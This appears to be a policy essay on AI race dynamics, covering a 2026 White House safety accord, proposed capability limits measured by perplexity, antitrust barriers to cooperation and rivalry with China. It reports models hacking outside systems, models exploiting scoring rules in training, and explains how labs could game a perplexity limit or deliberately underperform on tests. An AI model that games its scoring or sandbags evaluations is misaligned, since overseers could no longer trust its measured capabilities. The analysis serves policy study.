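Most theories of AI races leave out this mechanism because they include competition for customers or a prize but not for staff. It could matter a great deal, because an AI researcher choosing between two employers can judge their safety methods far better than a traveller can judge a booking agent, and a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. But applicants can see only what a company publishes or its employees tell them. They might reward a company for its written principles without knowing whether it tests its models against them, so recruitment could favour visible care over hidden care, as Holmstrom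 and Milgrom's theory predicts for customers.

The evidence is also one executive's account of his own company's success. Amodei doesn't name the practices that rivals copied, so outsiders can't check whether the rivals had already planned them. A better test would compare when several companies adopted a practice with records of what applicants told them before going elsewhere.

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the Race to the Top as a way to counter it. He also admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. By his account, then, a company could improve its rivals' safety practices while giving those rivals less time to apply them.

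Other leaders see less conflict. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September that "trust and innovation are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. His argument is reasonable for faults that customers can see. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it has a commercial interest in the race continuing.

By November, Amodei no longer thought setting an example was enough. His essay proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The laws would also limit speed, to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced development. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains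 that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What six companies agreed to sign

Agreements can be better evidence than essays because they show which restrictions rivals will accept together. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

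Under the accord, companies that train and release the most advanced models should have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
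3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it creates no legal requirements, penalties or limits on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

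The first layer covers alignment during training, so the accord does concern the goals agents end up with. But each company designs its own controls. Until the companies agree on standards, an auditor can confirm that a control works as the company intended, but not whether it is strict enough. For example, a developer's test for flattery might work but have a pass mark so low that every model passes.

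*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already had several of these practices in place. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what rivals would give up than of what they were already willing to do. Giving up speed would probably hurt them most, and the accord lets each company set its own pace.

Even so, a shared promise could help a company that wanted stricter audits but feared being the only one to pay for them. Outside evaluators could also help rivals keep track of each other, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

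The board committee might matter most when a company's staff are worried. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the story appeared during an event where OpenAI was presenting products designed to act more independently. If the report is right, the failure was due less to ignorance than OpenAI's account suggests. Staff could take such warnings to a committee independent of the executives, but this would help only if its members were willing to delay a product.

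The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### Limits on how capable AI may become

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman suggested a restriction that would affect speed: laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

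The proposal resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is easier to sustain when each firm can see if the other breaks away. An agreement between real laboratories would need a measure of capability that all of them could observe and trust.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of n tokens,

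perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a half has a perplexity of 2. Better predictors score lower, so a limit on capability would be a floor on perplexity. The measure is cheap to calculate and doesn't require anyone to judge the model's answers.

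Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A laboratory could cheat by adjusting a model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 50% and every other token less than 10%. The laboratory could lower the right token to 25% and spread the remaining 75% thinly over thousands of others. Perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but the right token would still be the model's first choice, so a user who always received the first choice would notice no difference. An inspector with full access to the model could probably detect this particular trick, but not from published figures alone.

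Kaplan also warned that the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make an agent much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep improving its agents without appearing to break the agreement. Models also learn to exploit their scoring rules during reinforcement learning, the problem Christiano described. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow one kind of progress while encouraging the kind most likely to give agents bad goals.

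In effect, the limit would be a proxy objective for the laboratories, which they could exploit as agents exploit proxies in training. Combining perplexity with tests of how well agents complete tasks would make the limit harder to exploit, but laboratories could deliberately do badly on those tests as well. Still, a rival answered OpenAI's proposal within a week by releasing data and offering to help. This suggests the companies are at least willing to discuss speed, though neither has yet agreed to a limit that would stop a model it wants to build.

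### When an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust investigation could deter AI laboratories from cooperating on safety, even where the cooperation would be lawful. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what antitrust law allows.

Anna and Ben's market shows why regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors. When their agents compete to maximise profit, each owner earns about 1,111. If the owners secretly agreed to sell only 25 units each, they would each earn 1,250 and the price would rise by 16.7. Two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models could also profit at their customers' expense, by selling their old models for longer without cutting prices. The delay would look the same to a regulator whether the companies had agreed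 to it for safety or for money.

The legal risk depends on how the companies cooperate. Felstead discusses joint safety tests, incident reporting, pooled computing power and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Joint tests leave each company free to decide what to sell and when. OpenAI and Anthropic tried one in 2025, when they evaluated the alignment of each other's models. A joint pause restricts output, so it is much harder to distinguish from a cartel, but it would also slow a race more than the other kinds of cooperation.

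Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing, or clearer guidance from regulators. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies recognised in their guidelines that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. The White House accord may reassure companies that the present government approves of their meetings, but that approval does not change antitrust law, and customers and state governments can bring their own cases. The kind of legislation Amodei proposes would avoid much of the problem, because companies would obey a common rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact.

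A company that doesn't want to slow down could also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its lawyers were really worried.

### Rivals in other countries

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology. These aims conflict to some extent, since export controls are meant to keep China behind and a safety agreement would need its cooperation.

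At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The White House has still taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes.

A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was training new models. Without that information, American companies could slow down only as far as they believed their lead allowed. If they were six months ahead, they could spend about six months on extra precautions before a Chinese developer caught up, assuming it kept its current pace. They would have less time if the precautions were easy to copy and the Chinese developer sped up in response, and more time if it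 also slowed down.
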